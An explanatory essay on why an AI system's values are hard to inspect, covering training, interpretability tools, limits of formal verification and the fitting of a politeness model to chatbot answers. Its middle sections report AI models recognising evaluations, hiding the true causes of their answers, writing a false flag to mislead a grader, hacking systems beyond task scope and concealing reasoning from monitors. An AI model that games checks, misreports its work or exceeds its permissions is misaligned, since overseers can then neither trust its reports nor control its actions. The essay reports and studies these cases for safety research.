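# The black-box problem in value alignment, and simulating human decisions as a way to open it

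## What the black-box problem is, and three ways a model of human decisions might help

The black-box problem in value alignment is the difficulty of telling which values an artificial intelligence (AI) system acts on when people can see what it does but not why. It is most pressing for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and they can check whether the answers look that way. But they cannot yet inspect a model to find out how much weight it gives to honesty relative to, say, pleasing the user.

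Several groups of researchers have proposed using models of human choice to address the black-box problem. Psychologists and economists have long built such models to describe how people weigh one goal against another. The models might help explain a machine's choices, or replace the machine's obscure way of choosing with a familiar one.

### How training produces a model

A language model is a neural network. Ordinary programs follow instructions that a programmer wrote, but neural networks learn their tasks from data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The network consists of layers of small processing units joined by connections, and each connection has a strength, a number called a weight. Text enters as numbers, each layer transforms them using its weights, and the last layer produces a probability for each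 word that might come next. The numbers that the layers compute along the way are called activations. The model's internals are its weights and activations.

Training sets the weights in two phases. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network an enormous collection of books, articles, code and forum conversations, and has it guess how each passage goes on. After each guess an algorithm shifts the weights a little, so that the word that really came next would have received a higher probability. In symbols, training pushes down the quantity

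$$-\log p(\text{actual next word} \mid \text{text so far})$$

averaged over the whole collection. (Models in fact work with fragments of words, but the principle is the same.) The exercise sounds humbler than it is. To continue a worked solution of 347 × 28 correctly, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out, a network needs a grasp of how to multiply long numbers. To continue a story about two rivals for a job, it needs some model of what each of them wants.

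The network at this stage continues text and is only a rudimentary assistant. Post-training is the later phase that turns it into a proper one. The developer supplies dialogues between a user and an assistant, and adjusts the weights so that helpful and accurate replies become more likely and harmful ones less so. Very often the guidance comes from comparisons. The model produces two replies to the same request, a human rater or another AI system picks the better one, and a second network learns to give each reply a score $r$ that accounts for the picks. A common assumption, the Bradley–Terry rule, ties the scores to the picks:

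$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Equal scores mean that raters pick each reply half the time, and a gap of 2 in A's favour means that they pick A about 88% of the time. The algorithm then changes the language model's weights so that its replies get high scores. Some newer methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a scoring network.

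Nobody in this process specifies how much the model should value honesty. When a rater chooses a blunt answer over a flattering one, the algorithm spreads the effect of that choice over billions of weights, on top of the effects of all the other training. The code that runs the finished model mostly multiplies and adds. A model with quite different values could run on the same code with different weights.

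Some developers do put principles in writing. Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic uses for Claude, has the model criticise and revise its own answers against a written list of principles during training. But the list shapes the weights only indirectly. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that nobody can reliably verify afterwards that a principle caused a given decision, even when the model cites it in its explanation.

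### What "value alignment" covers

Value alignment means making an AI system act in accordance with human values, though people also use the phrase for the question of whether a system does so. Neither use settles what a value is. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that they defined value alignment in diverse and often shallow ways, and sometimes not at all. It proposes defining value alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines that must put abstract values into practice in different contexts and balance the conflicting demands of different groups. Under that definition, a developer could not finish aligning a system before releasing it.

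It is even less clear what the field means by values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, annotated 94 alignment papers from 2016 to 2024. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described values. Some 82% used preferences, meaning what people choose when offered alternatives, as a stand-in for values, while 9% started from principles. Yet 90% treated values as measurable, and 91% did not say which group's values they meant.

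The 82% probably overstates the habit in alignment research at large, because the researchers found their papers by following citations to four influential works on training models with human feedback, which relies on preferences. The annotators agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value, compared with 85% to 89% on preferences and measurability, so the figure for defining value is the least reliable. It does fit what McKinlay and colleagues found in a different and larger sample.

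Keswani and colleagues describe a case that shows the gap between preferences and values. A hiring manager says that educational diversity matters but strongly favours candidates with degrees from elite universities. A system that learns from the manager's choices will favour those degrees too. Whether it is aligned with the manager depends on which counts as the manager's value, the stated principle or the habit, and no measurement of the system can settle that.

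### Two senses of "black box"

People use "black box" for two situations that call for different remedies. One is secrecy. The developer of a closed model lets the public query it but keeps its internals private, as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do with their leading models. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use "black-box" in this sense to distinguish commercial models from open-source ones, whose weights anyone can download.

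In the stricter sense, a black box is a system whose outputs people can see but whose workings nobody understands, not even someone who has all its weights, the numbers it computes with. Publishing the weights ends the secrecy but doesn't explain how the system works. A system can also be secret but well understood. A bank, for example, may fully understand a credit-scoring formula that it hides from applicants. The alignment problem concerns black boxes in the stricter sense, but closed models add a practical obstacle because outside researchers can study only their outputs.

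In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, contrasted language models with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature. When a language model summarises a financial document, its makers cannot say precisely why it chose one word over another. Inside the model they find what Amodei called "vast matrices of billions of numbers". Researchers have since worked out more of what those numbers do, but they are still far from a full account. Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the Anthropic team that studies models' internals had shifted its focus from fully understanding their mechanisms to safety work that would produce results sooner.

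Smart and colleagues cite Olivia Guest's objection that designers do know the mechanism of these networks, because they built them, and that claiming otherwise is a form of mysticism. The two sides are partly talking about different levels of explanation. Amodei grants that developers choose the architecture, the kind of data and the training algorithm, and Guest is right that the arithmetic isn't mysterious. But knowing the arithmetic doesn't explain why a network makes a particular choice, such as which of two patients should get a kidney.

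### Predicting, explaining and verifying

Kidney allocation is a useful test case because two AIs can choose the same patient for different reasons. Keswani and colleagues imagine a hospital that requires an AI to decide, on a physician's behalf, which dying patient will receive an available kidney. One AI decides as the physician would when calm and rested. Another makes similar decisions through a process foreign to the physician.

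An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose each system uses the years of life a transplant would add, the years a patient has spent waiting, and the patient's number of dependents. A *tallying* system gives a patient one point for each fact on which that patient does better, and it counts only whether a patient has any dependents, not how many. A *scoring* system adds the years gained, the years waited and two points for every dependent.

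| Patient | Years gained | Years waited | Dependents | Total in the scoring system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 | 5 | 1 | 19 |
| Ben | 8 | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| Carl | 11 | 4 | 4 | 23 |

Both systems choose Ana over Ben, but they disagree about Ana and Carl. The tallying system chooses Ana by two points to none, because both patients have dependents and so that feature favours neither. The scoring system chooses Carl. If large families were rare in the hospital's records, the two systems would agree on nearly every past case, and nobody would notice that only the scoring system gives weight to each additional child. Both rules are plausible. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) mentions interviews in which some people considered only whether a patient had any dependents, and others counted the features in a patient's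 favour.

Predicting a system means saying which patient it will recommend before seeing its output. We can test a predictor by holding back some cases and counting how many it gets right. A neural network trained on the tallying system's past decisions might pass with almost no errors, but it would still represent the rule as what Cousins and colleagues call an "approximately-equivalent but hopelessly opaque process".

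A faithful explanation names what actually caused the output, not just something that sounds right. For example, "Ana was chosen over Ben because she came out ahead on more of the three facts" is a faithful explanation of the tallying system's choice. It would not be faithful for the scoring system, even though Ana is ahead on all three facts, because that system added up amounts and never counted who was ahead on more facts.

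Verification means checking the explanation against the system. One way is to change a single fact and keep the rest the same. If Carl has one child, both systems prefer Ana. If he has four, the tallying system should still prefer her. If the recommendation changes, the tallying explanation is false. If it doesn't, the explanation has passed one test, but an opaque network that mimics tallying would pass it too. Checking further requires either a way to interpret the system's internals or a system simple enough to read.

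Research on values in language models can shift from explanation to prediction almost unnoticed. Norhashim and Hahn (2024), in *Measuring Human-AI Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, wrote that uncovering a model's alignment is fundamentally a task of explainability. They then repeatedly gave GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, scenarios from a collection of moral stories and sorted its choices under a list of human values. They tested outputs because findings about one model's internals are unlikely to carry over to others, and output tests let researchers compare many models quickly. But the resulting profile describes what a model tends to choose without explaining why, as the hospital's record of past recommendations would.

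### Three uses for a model of human decisions

A cognitive model is a formula or procedure, tested on people, that predicts choices from a few parameters with a psychological meaning. Suppose a friend asks how a cake tasted, and it was dreadful. The person answering wants to be truthful, to be kind, and to make a certain impression. A cognitive model of polite speech gives each goal a utility weight, a number for how much it counts against the others, and uses the weights to calculate how likely the person is to say "terrible" or "not amazing". The model can then describe differences in what people say using only a few weights.

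The most direct use of a model of human decisions is to treat the machine as a participant in a psychology experiment. Murthy and colleagues give language models the same short scenarios that psychologists gave to people, then find which weights in the decision model make the language models' answers most probable. The method needs only answers, so it works on closed models. Someone could use it on a system that recommends who should receive a kidney, to estimate how much weight the system gives to a patient having a dependent. A few named weights are easier to discuss than a system's billions of unlabeled parameters.

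The names are also the weak point, because their meaning comes from experiments on people. A weighted sum fitted to the tallying system would produce a weight for each dependent, even though the system contains no such weight. A fitted model would open the black box only if it could predict answers in situations unlike those used to fit it. Its weights would also have to correspond to something inside the machine, so that changing it would change the answers as the formula implies.

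Another approach is to build the machine to decide as people do. Cousins and colleagues learn a two-step rule from one person's choices between pairs of patients. The rule first edits each fact, for instance by ignoring it or reducing it to "any or none", and then combines the edited facts into a decision. Since the machine runs on this rule, anyone can see how it decides by reading the rule. This readable system replaces a chatbot for one narrow kind of decision, but it does not explain how an existing chatbot works.

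This approach requires evidence about the person rather than the machine. The rule would have to match the physician's choices about as well as an opaque model does, and it would have to be the rule the physician actually uses, not just one that yields the same choices. A readable formula may not describe how anyone at the hospital thinks. Choices alone may not show which rule the physician uses, so Keswani and colleagues suggest further evidence, such as which facts people look up first, where their eyes rest, and what they say when they think aloud. They would also want the physician to endorse the rule, since an accurate model of decisions made while tired would reproduce the effects of fatigue.

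The remaining use involves a model of human decisions only in a loose sense, because it relies on everyday knowledge of what sort of person does what instead of a formula. Marks and colleagues propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. A persona is the character, with apparent traits and values, that a model presents when it answers. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short version of the proposal for lay readers, compares discussing the Assistant's psychology to discussing Hamlet's, which makes sense although Hamlet is not real. If a chatbot's character were cautious and keen on equal treatment, a user could try to guess from those traits whether it would recommend Ana or Carl.

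Almost any answer can be attributed to some trait afterwards, so the account would have to predict behaviour that nobody had seen when they described the character. The traits would also have to match internal patterns that drive the model's answers, and the character would have to be nearly the only thing shaping the model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the network has sources of agency outside the Assistant. Anthropic also worries that longer and more intensive post-training could make future systems less like personas.

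## Why a language model's values are hard to inspect

Developers would have less need for models of human decisions if they could inspect a language model's values directly. They can watch what the model does, read what it writes about its reasons, examine its internals, or try to prove properties of it mathematically. All of these methods produce evidence, but so far none can establish which values a model acts on.

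### The same behaviour fits opposite goals

In the kidney example, the tallying and scoring systems gave different results for Carl, so the right test case could distinguish them. But some rival accounts of a system predict the same behavior in every possible case. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer who knows exactly what an agent does in every situation still cannot deduce what the agent wants.

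Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about people. A machine built to serve someone's goals might try to infer them from behaviour, but people forget things, hold false beliefs and make systematic mistakes. What a person does therefore depends on two unknowns. One is the goal, a reward function $R$ that gives each action in each situation a number. The other is the planner $p$, the procedure that turns a goal into actions, biases included. The observer sees only the policy $\pi$, which specifies what the person does in each situation. A planner and a goal explain the behaviour perfectly whenever

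$$p(R) = \pi$$

and a great many pairs satisfy this equation.

Nothing in the proof depends on the agent being human. Suppose a chatbot that reads weak business plans can either criticise or flatter, and it always criticises. Let $R$ give 1 to criticism and 0 to flattery. At least three accounts fit:

| Account of the chatbot | Worth of criticising | Worth of flattering | Rule for choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
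| Rational, with goal $R$ | 1 | 0 | Take the higher number |
| Anti-rational, with goal $-R$ | −1 | 0 | Take the lower number |
| No goal | 0 | 0 | Criticise, whatever the numbers |

The chatbot could be rational and value candour, or it could value flattery but be anti-rational, always doing the opposite of what would get it what it wants. A third account is that it follows the rule "criticise everyone". Testing it on another thousand business plans would not show which account is right, because all three predict criticism every time. If it turned out to flatter novelists, an observer could make all three fit again by swapping the values placed on candour and flattery for novelists in the first two accounts and changing the rule in the third to "flatter novelists, criticise everyone else".

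The difference matters when someone relies on the goal as well as the behaviour. A more capable successor would criticise if it pursued $R$ but flatter if it pursued $-R$. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the danger by regret, the gap between the best result achievable under a goal and the result a policy gets. If the observer cannot rule out any goal, every policy the machine could follow risks a regret at least half as large as the worst possible.

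Preferring the simplest account can't separate a goal from its opposite, even though an agent that fails every time looks contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the goal. Running the planner on the goal generates the behaviour, so the program for any pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. The three accounts in the table come close to that minimum. A programmer can get the goalless account by taking a program for the behaviour and adding an instruction to ignore all goals. Turning a rational account into its anti-rational version takes little more than adding two minus signs.

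A sensible observer's account is probably longer than any of these. In one experiment, the irrelevant last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of the buyers would have to state how strong this bias is, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture. Their formal result also assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language in which the sensible account is a single symbol.

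People judge one another's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they could not have learned these from observation alone. Someone who calls a chatbot candid because it criticises bad plans assumes that it is good at achieving its aims. That is reasonable for a system that performs well on so many tasks, but its behaviour doesn't prove it. Cognitive models also include an assumption of this kind in their formulas, and even then it may be impossible to distinguish the effects of different parameters from the chatbot's answers.

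### Tests that a model may recognise

Developers test a model in a small number of situations and then release it into a vast number of others. Its behavior in tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave after release if it can tell a test from real use.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by translating the model's activations into English. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, and the testers watch whether it resorts to blackmail. In one run it did not, and its written reasoning mentioned no suspicion that the scenario was staged. But the translated activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

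The researchers then ran 16 evaluations, translated activations at 50 random points in each response, and flagged the response if any translation referred to a test. For comparison, they flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%), both of which were about designing evaluations. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never wrote that it might be in a test.

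Nobody can directly observe what the model takes its situation to be, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when it should. They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, and the rate fell or stayed the same on all of them, though some of the falls were small enough that they could be due to chance. The rates are useful for comparing tests, but a rate of 20% does not mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being in a test.

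An experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues, cited in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026), suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. After further training on texts that describe how evaluations work, the models refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. A good score may therefore partly measure how well a model recognises the benchmark.

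### What a model writes about its reasons

Many models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. These steps would be the most convenient evidence of a model's values if they faithfully reflected how it reached its answer. Keswani and colleagues quote a 2025 study by Barez and colleagues that found such reasoning "frequently unfaithful", and they add that researchers still don't know whether anyone can ever fully assess its faithfulness.

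Researchers can investigate by planting a cause and checking whether the model mentions it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a test devised by Nitishinskaya and Schoen, in which a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100. In one condition, the instructions preceding the conversation contained a line of code that gave a reward of 0.2 for even numbers. The model always gave an odd number when that line was absent, but when it was present, the model almost always gave an even number, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward.

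The comparison between conditions identifies the cause, which the model's own text leaves out. The researchers confirmed it by editing the model's activations. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text translation of the activations, converted the edited text back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activations at a single point in the prompt. Odd answers became much more common, and a random change had less effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the model's behaviour on this prompt is brittle, so the result shows that a model's text can omit a hidden cause but doesn't measure how often this happens.

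A model can also give a correct answer but a misleading account of how it reached it. In another case, a user asked the same model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately. A reader would assume that the figure came from the tool. The translations, and a separate method for tracing causes through the network, both suggested that the model had computed the answer while reading the question.

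Sometimes the text a model writes is plainly false. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using a macro, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The translated activations described the line as a way to mislead the grader.

A model's written reasoning can still reveal misbehavior. Großmann describes an investigation by the evaluation group METR into an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent wrote that the exploit was outside the intended scope, then decided to continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Investigators learned something from that admission, but if the agent had not written it, they could not have concluded that the agent was behaving well.

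This evidence may also be getting weaker. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Penalising a model for suspicious reasoning is risky. Großmann cites studies in which training against a monitor that reads the chain of thought encouraged concealment.

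### What researchers can read inside a network

Anthropic's collection of interpretability papers, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, notes in introducing a 2022 study that neural networks often seem to pack many unrelated concepts into a single neuron, or small processing unit. Inspecting a model's internals would be easy if each neuron stood for one concept, because researchers could then look for the honesty neuron. The leading explanation for the packing is superposition, in which a network with more concepts to represent than neurons spreads each concept over several neurons and reuses those neurons for other concepts.

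A small invented example shows how three concepts can share two neurons. Each concept corresponds to a pair of activations:

$$\text{flattery} = (1,\ 0), \quad \text{medicine} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad \text{French} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

To check for a concept, the next layer multiplies each current activation by the matching number in that concept's pair and adds the results. If the text contains only flattery, flattery scores 1 and the other two concepts score −½, so a layer that discards negative scores detects only flattery. If the text contains both flattery and medicine, those two concepts score only ½ each. This works well as long as the concepts rarely occur together. But a researcher who watches only the first neuron will see it react to all three concepts and may not be able to tell what it represents.

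Researchers have tried to undo this mixing with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a list of activations $h$ as a sum of a few patterns $d_i$ from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Most of the strengths $f_i$ are zero for any given text. Researchers try to name each pattern, or feature, by looking at the texts that activate it. Anthropic applied the method to a one-layer model in 2023 and to Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, where some features appeared relevant to safety. In 2025 Anthropic added circuit tracing, which follows the steps of a model's computation on a single prompt.

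In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes that networks are so tangled and argues that the field misread its early evidence, some of which Cammarata helped produce. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started could interpret only about 1.7% of a model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata now estimates, from a preliminary audit of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, that roughly 90% of what the essay calls neuron poles have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. These percentages depend on what counts as one job, and Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works, also found that neurons are predictable and that short descriptions fit them.

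If Cammarata is right, researchers have a much better vocabulary for describing networks than they expected, but they would still have to work out how the parts combine. A neuron that detects flattery might help a model flatter, avoid flattering, or translate a flattering letter. How much weight a model gives to honesty over kindness would depend on the combined effect of many such neurons on its answers across many situations.

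Current tools can trace a narrow case of this kind. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got them all right. When they added a statement that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing. Features that detect harm interacted with features for refusal, which made the model attend less to the correct answer. Turning down a single refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. The explanation is verified in the same sense as in the kidney example, because changing the supposed cause changed the result. It covers only one behaviour in one small model, and Anthropic describes the work in that series as preliminary.

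Without checks like this one, a plausible reading of a network may mean nothing. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance matches. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that sparse autoencoders and other popular tools can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing and so have no values to find. They want researchers to treat each explanation as a statistical estimate, state its uncertainty, and test it against explicit alternatives. They also ask whether the data can single out one explanation, which is the same problem as with the three chatbots, but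 with activations in place of behaviour.

Two leading teams no longer mainly aim to explain models completely. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* how Google DeepMind's team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering over the previous year. A year later, Lindsey announced a similar shift at Anthropic, in favour of work likely to improve safety within 18 months. Lindsey explained that Claude and other systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and that investigators needed to know what had driven those decisions. They also needed a way to monitor models whose written reasoning was becoming less informative.

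For monitoring, Lindsey sees an increasingly urgent need for better tools that inspect activations directly. The translation method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used is one such tool. It starts with two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a list of activations $h$ and writes a description $z$. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the numbers. Training reduces the error

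$$\lVert h - \text{reconstruction}(z) \rVert^2$$

so the verbaliser does better when its description carries more information about the activations. The finished systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the numbers.

The translations helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. They showed the model treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it produced any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated replies.

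In a test more relevant to values, researchers examined a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that its makers had trained to do whatever it predicted the scoring network used in post-training would rate highly, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this motive. An AI investigator that could read the translations found the motive without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. However, the researchers had planted the motive and knew what the investigator should find.

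The training objective rewards descriptions that allow reconstruction, whether or not they are true. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Such errors were common, and further training did not make them much rarer. A reader can catch this one by checking the passage, but can't check a claim about what the model was aiming for in the same way. The researchers therefore put more trust in broad themes that recur at several points in a text, and they use other methods to test anything important.

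Other tools give less information, but less of it is made up. The Jacobian lens estimates which concepts a model represents in its middle layers, using the average effect of small changes in activations. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by grouping similar activations and discarding the groups that gave poor readings. The improved version reveals intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, but it lists concepts without showing how the model ranks them.

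### What a proof could settle

A mathematical proof would avoid the limits of testing because it would cover every input, including those nobody thought to try. Computer scientists already prove properties of some programs. The results for neural networks, which Großmann reviews, are discouraging for any general method.

Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the network's size. Each unit in these networks outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged, so it is either off or on. A network with 300 units has up to $2^{300}$ combinations of off and on, or about $10^{90}$, and in the worst case a verifier may have to search an enormous number of them.

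Agarwal applied this kind of analysis to alignment in 2026. Deciding whether a simple feed-forward network satisfies a non-trivial alignment property on all inputs is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the problem Katz and colleagues studied. For systems that can carry out any computation, the question is undecidable, which means no program can answer it correctly in every case. Agarwal also showed that a finite number of observations cannot in general certify such a property when the range of inputs is unlimited.

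Undecidability requires unlimited memory, and a chatbot with a maximum prompt length has only finitely many possible prompts. But there are still too many to check. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are $10^{500}$ possible prompts of just 100 fragments.

These results concern the worst case. Großmann argues that alignment is not solvable in general, but accepts that narrow, well-specified goals may be achievable under restricted conditions. For example, a developer might prove that an agent can take only actions on an approved list by verifying the ordinary program that relays the agent's commands, without analysing the network.

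How hard a system is to verify also depends on its design. In the scoring system for kidneys, each year of waiting adds exactly one point, so an extra year can never lower a patient's total. That argument covers every possible patient. A neural network that imitated the scoring system almost perfectly would not allow such a simple proof, and verifying it might require the search that Katz and colleagues described. A chatbot's honesty is even harder to verify, because someone must first define honesty precisely enough for a computer to check.

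## Fitting a model of human choice to a language model's answers

A language model's answers cannot prove what it values, but with some added assumptions, researchers can use them to estimate how much weight it gives to different values. Murthy and colleagues take those assumptions from the psychologists' formula for polite speech, which includes weights for being truthful, being kind and how the speaker comes across.

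The formula comes from *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2020), which aimed to explain why people say things like "it wasn't terrible". The phrase is vaguer than "it was bad" and much less flattering than "it was amazing", so a speaker who cared only about truth, or only about kindness, would have little reason to use it.

### How the politeness formula works

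Suppose Ann has tasted Bob's cake and thinks it deserves one star out of five. She can call it terrible, bad, good or amazing, or put "not" in front of any of these words. The formula predicts her choice using a chain of imagined listeners and speakers, each reasoning about the one before.

The chain starts with a literal listener, who takes words at face value. After hearing an utterance $u$, this listener believes in each possible rating $s$ to the degree

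$$P_{L_0}(s \mid u) \propto [\![u]\!](s)\, P(s)$$

Here $P(s)$ is the probability the listener gave to rating $s$ before hearing $u$, which the formula assumes is the same for every rating. $[\![u]\!](s)$ is the probability that $u$ truly describes a cake with rating $s$.

The first speaker chooses words for the literal listener and wants both to inform and to please. An utterance informs if it leads the listener to believe in the true rating, and it pleases if it leads the listener to expect many stars. A number $\phi$ between 0 and 1 sets the balance:

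$$P_{S_1}(u \mid s, \phi) \propto \exp\Big(\alpha\big[\phi \ln P_{L_0}(s \mid u) + (1-\phi)\, \mathbb{E}(\text{stars} \mid u)\big]\Big)$$

This is a softmax rule, so the speaker picks higher-scoring utterances more often but doesn't always pick the best one. If $\alpha$ is 0, the speaker picks at random, and as $\alpha$ grows, the speaker picks the best utterance more often.

The table works through a 1-star cake with $\alpha = 1$, three utterances and invented beliefs for the literal listener.

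| Utterance | Listener's probability of 1 star | Stars the listener expects | Share if φ = 0.9 | Share if φ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrible" | 0.8 | 1.2 | 66% | 21% |
| "Not amazing" | 0.3 | 2.2 | 30% | 31% |
| "Good" | 0.02 | 4 | 3% | 48% |

The logarithm of 0.8 is −0.22, so with $\phi = 0.9$ the score for "terrible" is 0.9 × (−0.22) + 0.1 × 1.2, or −0.08. Its exponential is 0.92. The same steps give 0.42 for "not amazing" and 0.04 for "good". The three exponentials add up to about 1.39, and 0.92 is 66% of that. Lowering $\phi$ to 0.3 gives most of the weight to the expected stars, and "good" becomes the most common reply to a cake that deserves one star.

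The next person in the chain is a listener who knows that speakers have motives. This listener works backwards from the words to both the rating and the speaker's $\phi$:

$$P_{L_1}(s, \phi \mid u) \propto P_{S_1}(u \mid s, \phi)\, P(s)\, P(\phi)$$

As a simpler case, suppose the listener already knows that the cake deserves one star and thinks $\phi$ is equally likely to be 0.9 (a truthful speaker) or 0.3 (a kind one). Truthful speakers say "terrible" 66% of the time and kind ones 21%, so a listener who hears "terrible" puts the chance that the speaker is truthful at 76%. After "good", the chance is 6%. After "not amazing", it is about 50%, because both types of speaker say it equally often.

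The second speaker, whose choices the formula is meant to predict, anticipates these inferences and so acquires a third goal, which is to make a certain impression. The total utility of an utterance is

$$U_{\text{total}} = \omega_{\text{inf}} \ln P_{L_1}(s \mid u) + \omega_{\text{soc}}\, \mathbb{E}_{L_1}(\text{stars} \mid u) + \omega_{\text{pre}} \ln P_{L_1}(\phi \mid u)$$

and the speaker again chooses by softmax, with probability proportional to $\exp(\alpha U_{\text{total}})$. The three weights sum to 1. They say how much the speaker cares about informing the listener, pleasing the listener, and appearing to have the balance $\phi$. Someone who wants to look both truthful and kind has a reason to say "not amazing", because blunt and glowing words each give the listener the wrong idea.

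At this level $\phi$ is the balance the speaker wants to appear to have, and no longer measures how much the speaker cares about the truth. A flatterer who hopes to pass for a frank critic therefore has a high $\phi$. The weights $\omega$ describe the speaker's goals.

### From answers back to weights

Fitting runs the calculation in reverse. Suppose a chatbot describes a 1-star cake 100 times and says "terrible" 66 times, "not amazing" 31 times and "good" 3 times. If it chose like the first speaker with $\alpha = 1$, each candidate $\phi$ would give these counts a probability proportional to

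$$p_{\text{terrible}}^{66} \times p_{\text{not amazing}}^{31} \times p_{\text{good}}^{3}$$

The counts are more than $10^{29}$ times as probable under $\phi = 0.9$ as under $\phi = 0.3$, but only about three times as probable as under $\phi = 0.8$, which predicts shares of 61%, 34% and 6%. A hundred answers can therefore rule out a kind speaker and still leave a range of possible values for $\phi$.

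Matters get worse when the researcher doesn't know $\alpha$ either. Suppose the chatbot may say only "terrible" or "good". Taking the ratio of the two shares gives

$$\ln \frac{p_{\text{terrible}}}{p_{\text{good}}} = \alpha\,(6.49\,\phi - 2.8)$$

If the chatbot says "terrible" three times as often as "good", the left side is $\ln 3$, or 1.10. With $\alpha = 1$ the equation gives $\phi = 0.60$, and with $\alpha = 2$ it gives $\phi = 0.52$. So a fairly erratic chatbot that leans towards the truth gives the same split of answers as a steadier one that is closer to neutral. Collecting more answers to the same question would not show which pair of values is right.

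Adding options helps, but only somewhat. With "not amazing" on the list, the erratic chatbot's shares are about 46%, 38% and 15%, and the steadier one's are 44%, 42% and 15%, so telling them apart would take several hundred answers. The real experiments offer eight utterances for every rating from best to worst, which constrains the parameters much more, but they also have more parameters to estimate.

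### The human baseline

Yoon and colleagues recruited 202 people in the United States online and gave each of them 12 short scenarios. In one scenario, for example, someone recited a poem and asked an expert for an opinion. Participants knew how many hearts, from zero to three, the expert thought the poem deserved, and they chose what the expert would say if the aim was to be informative, kind, or both. As the researchers had predicted, when the work was bad and the aim was to be both informative and kind, participants turned to phrases such as "it wasn't terrible".

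The formula accounted for 97% of the variation in these choices, but a version without the kindness goal accounted for 96%, so this measure barely distinguished them. A Bayes factor, which penalises needless flexibility by averaging a formula's success over all the values its parameters could have taken, favoured the full formula by at least 50,000 to 1. Only the full formula reproduced the strong preference for "not terrible" and "not bad" when the work was at its worst.

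The value of $\phi$ depended heavily on which goals the formula included:

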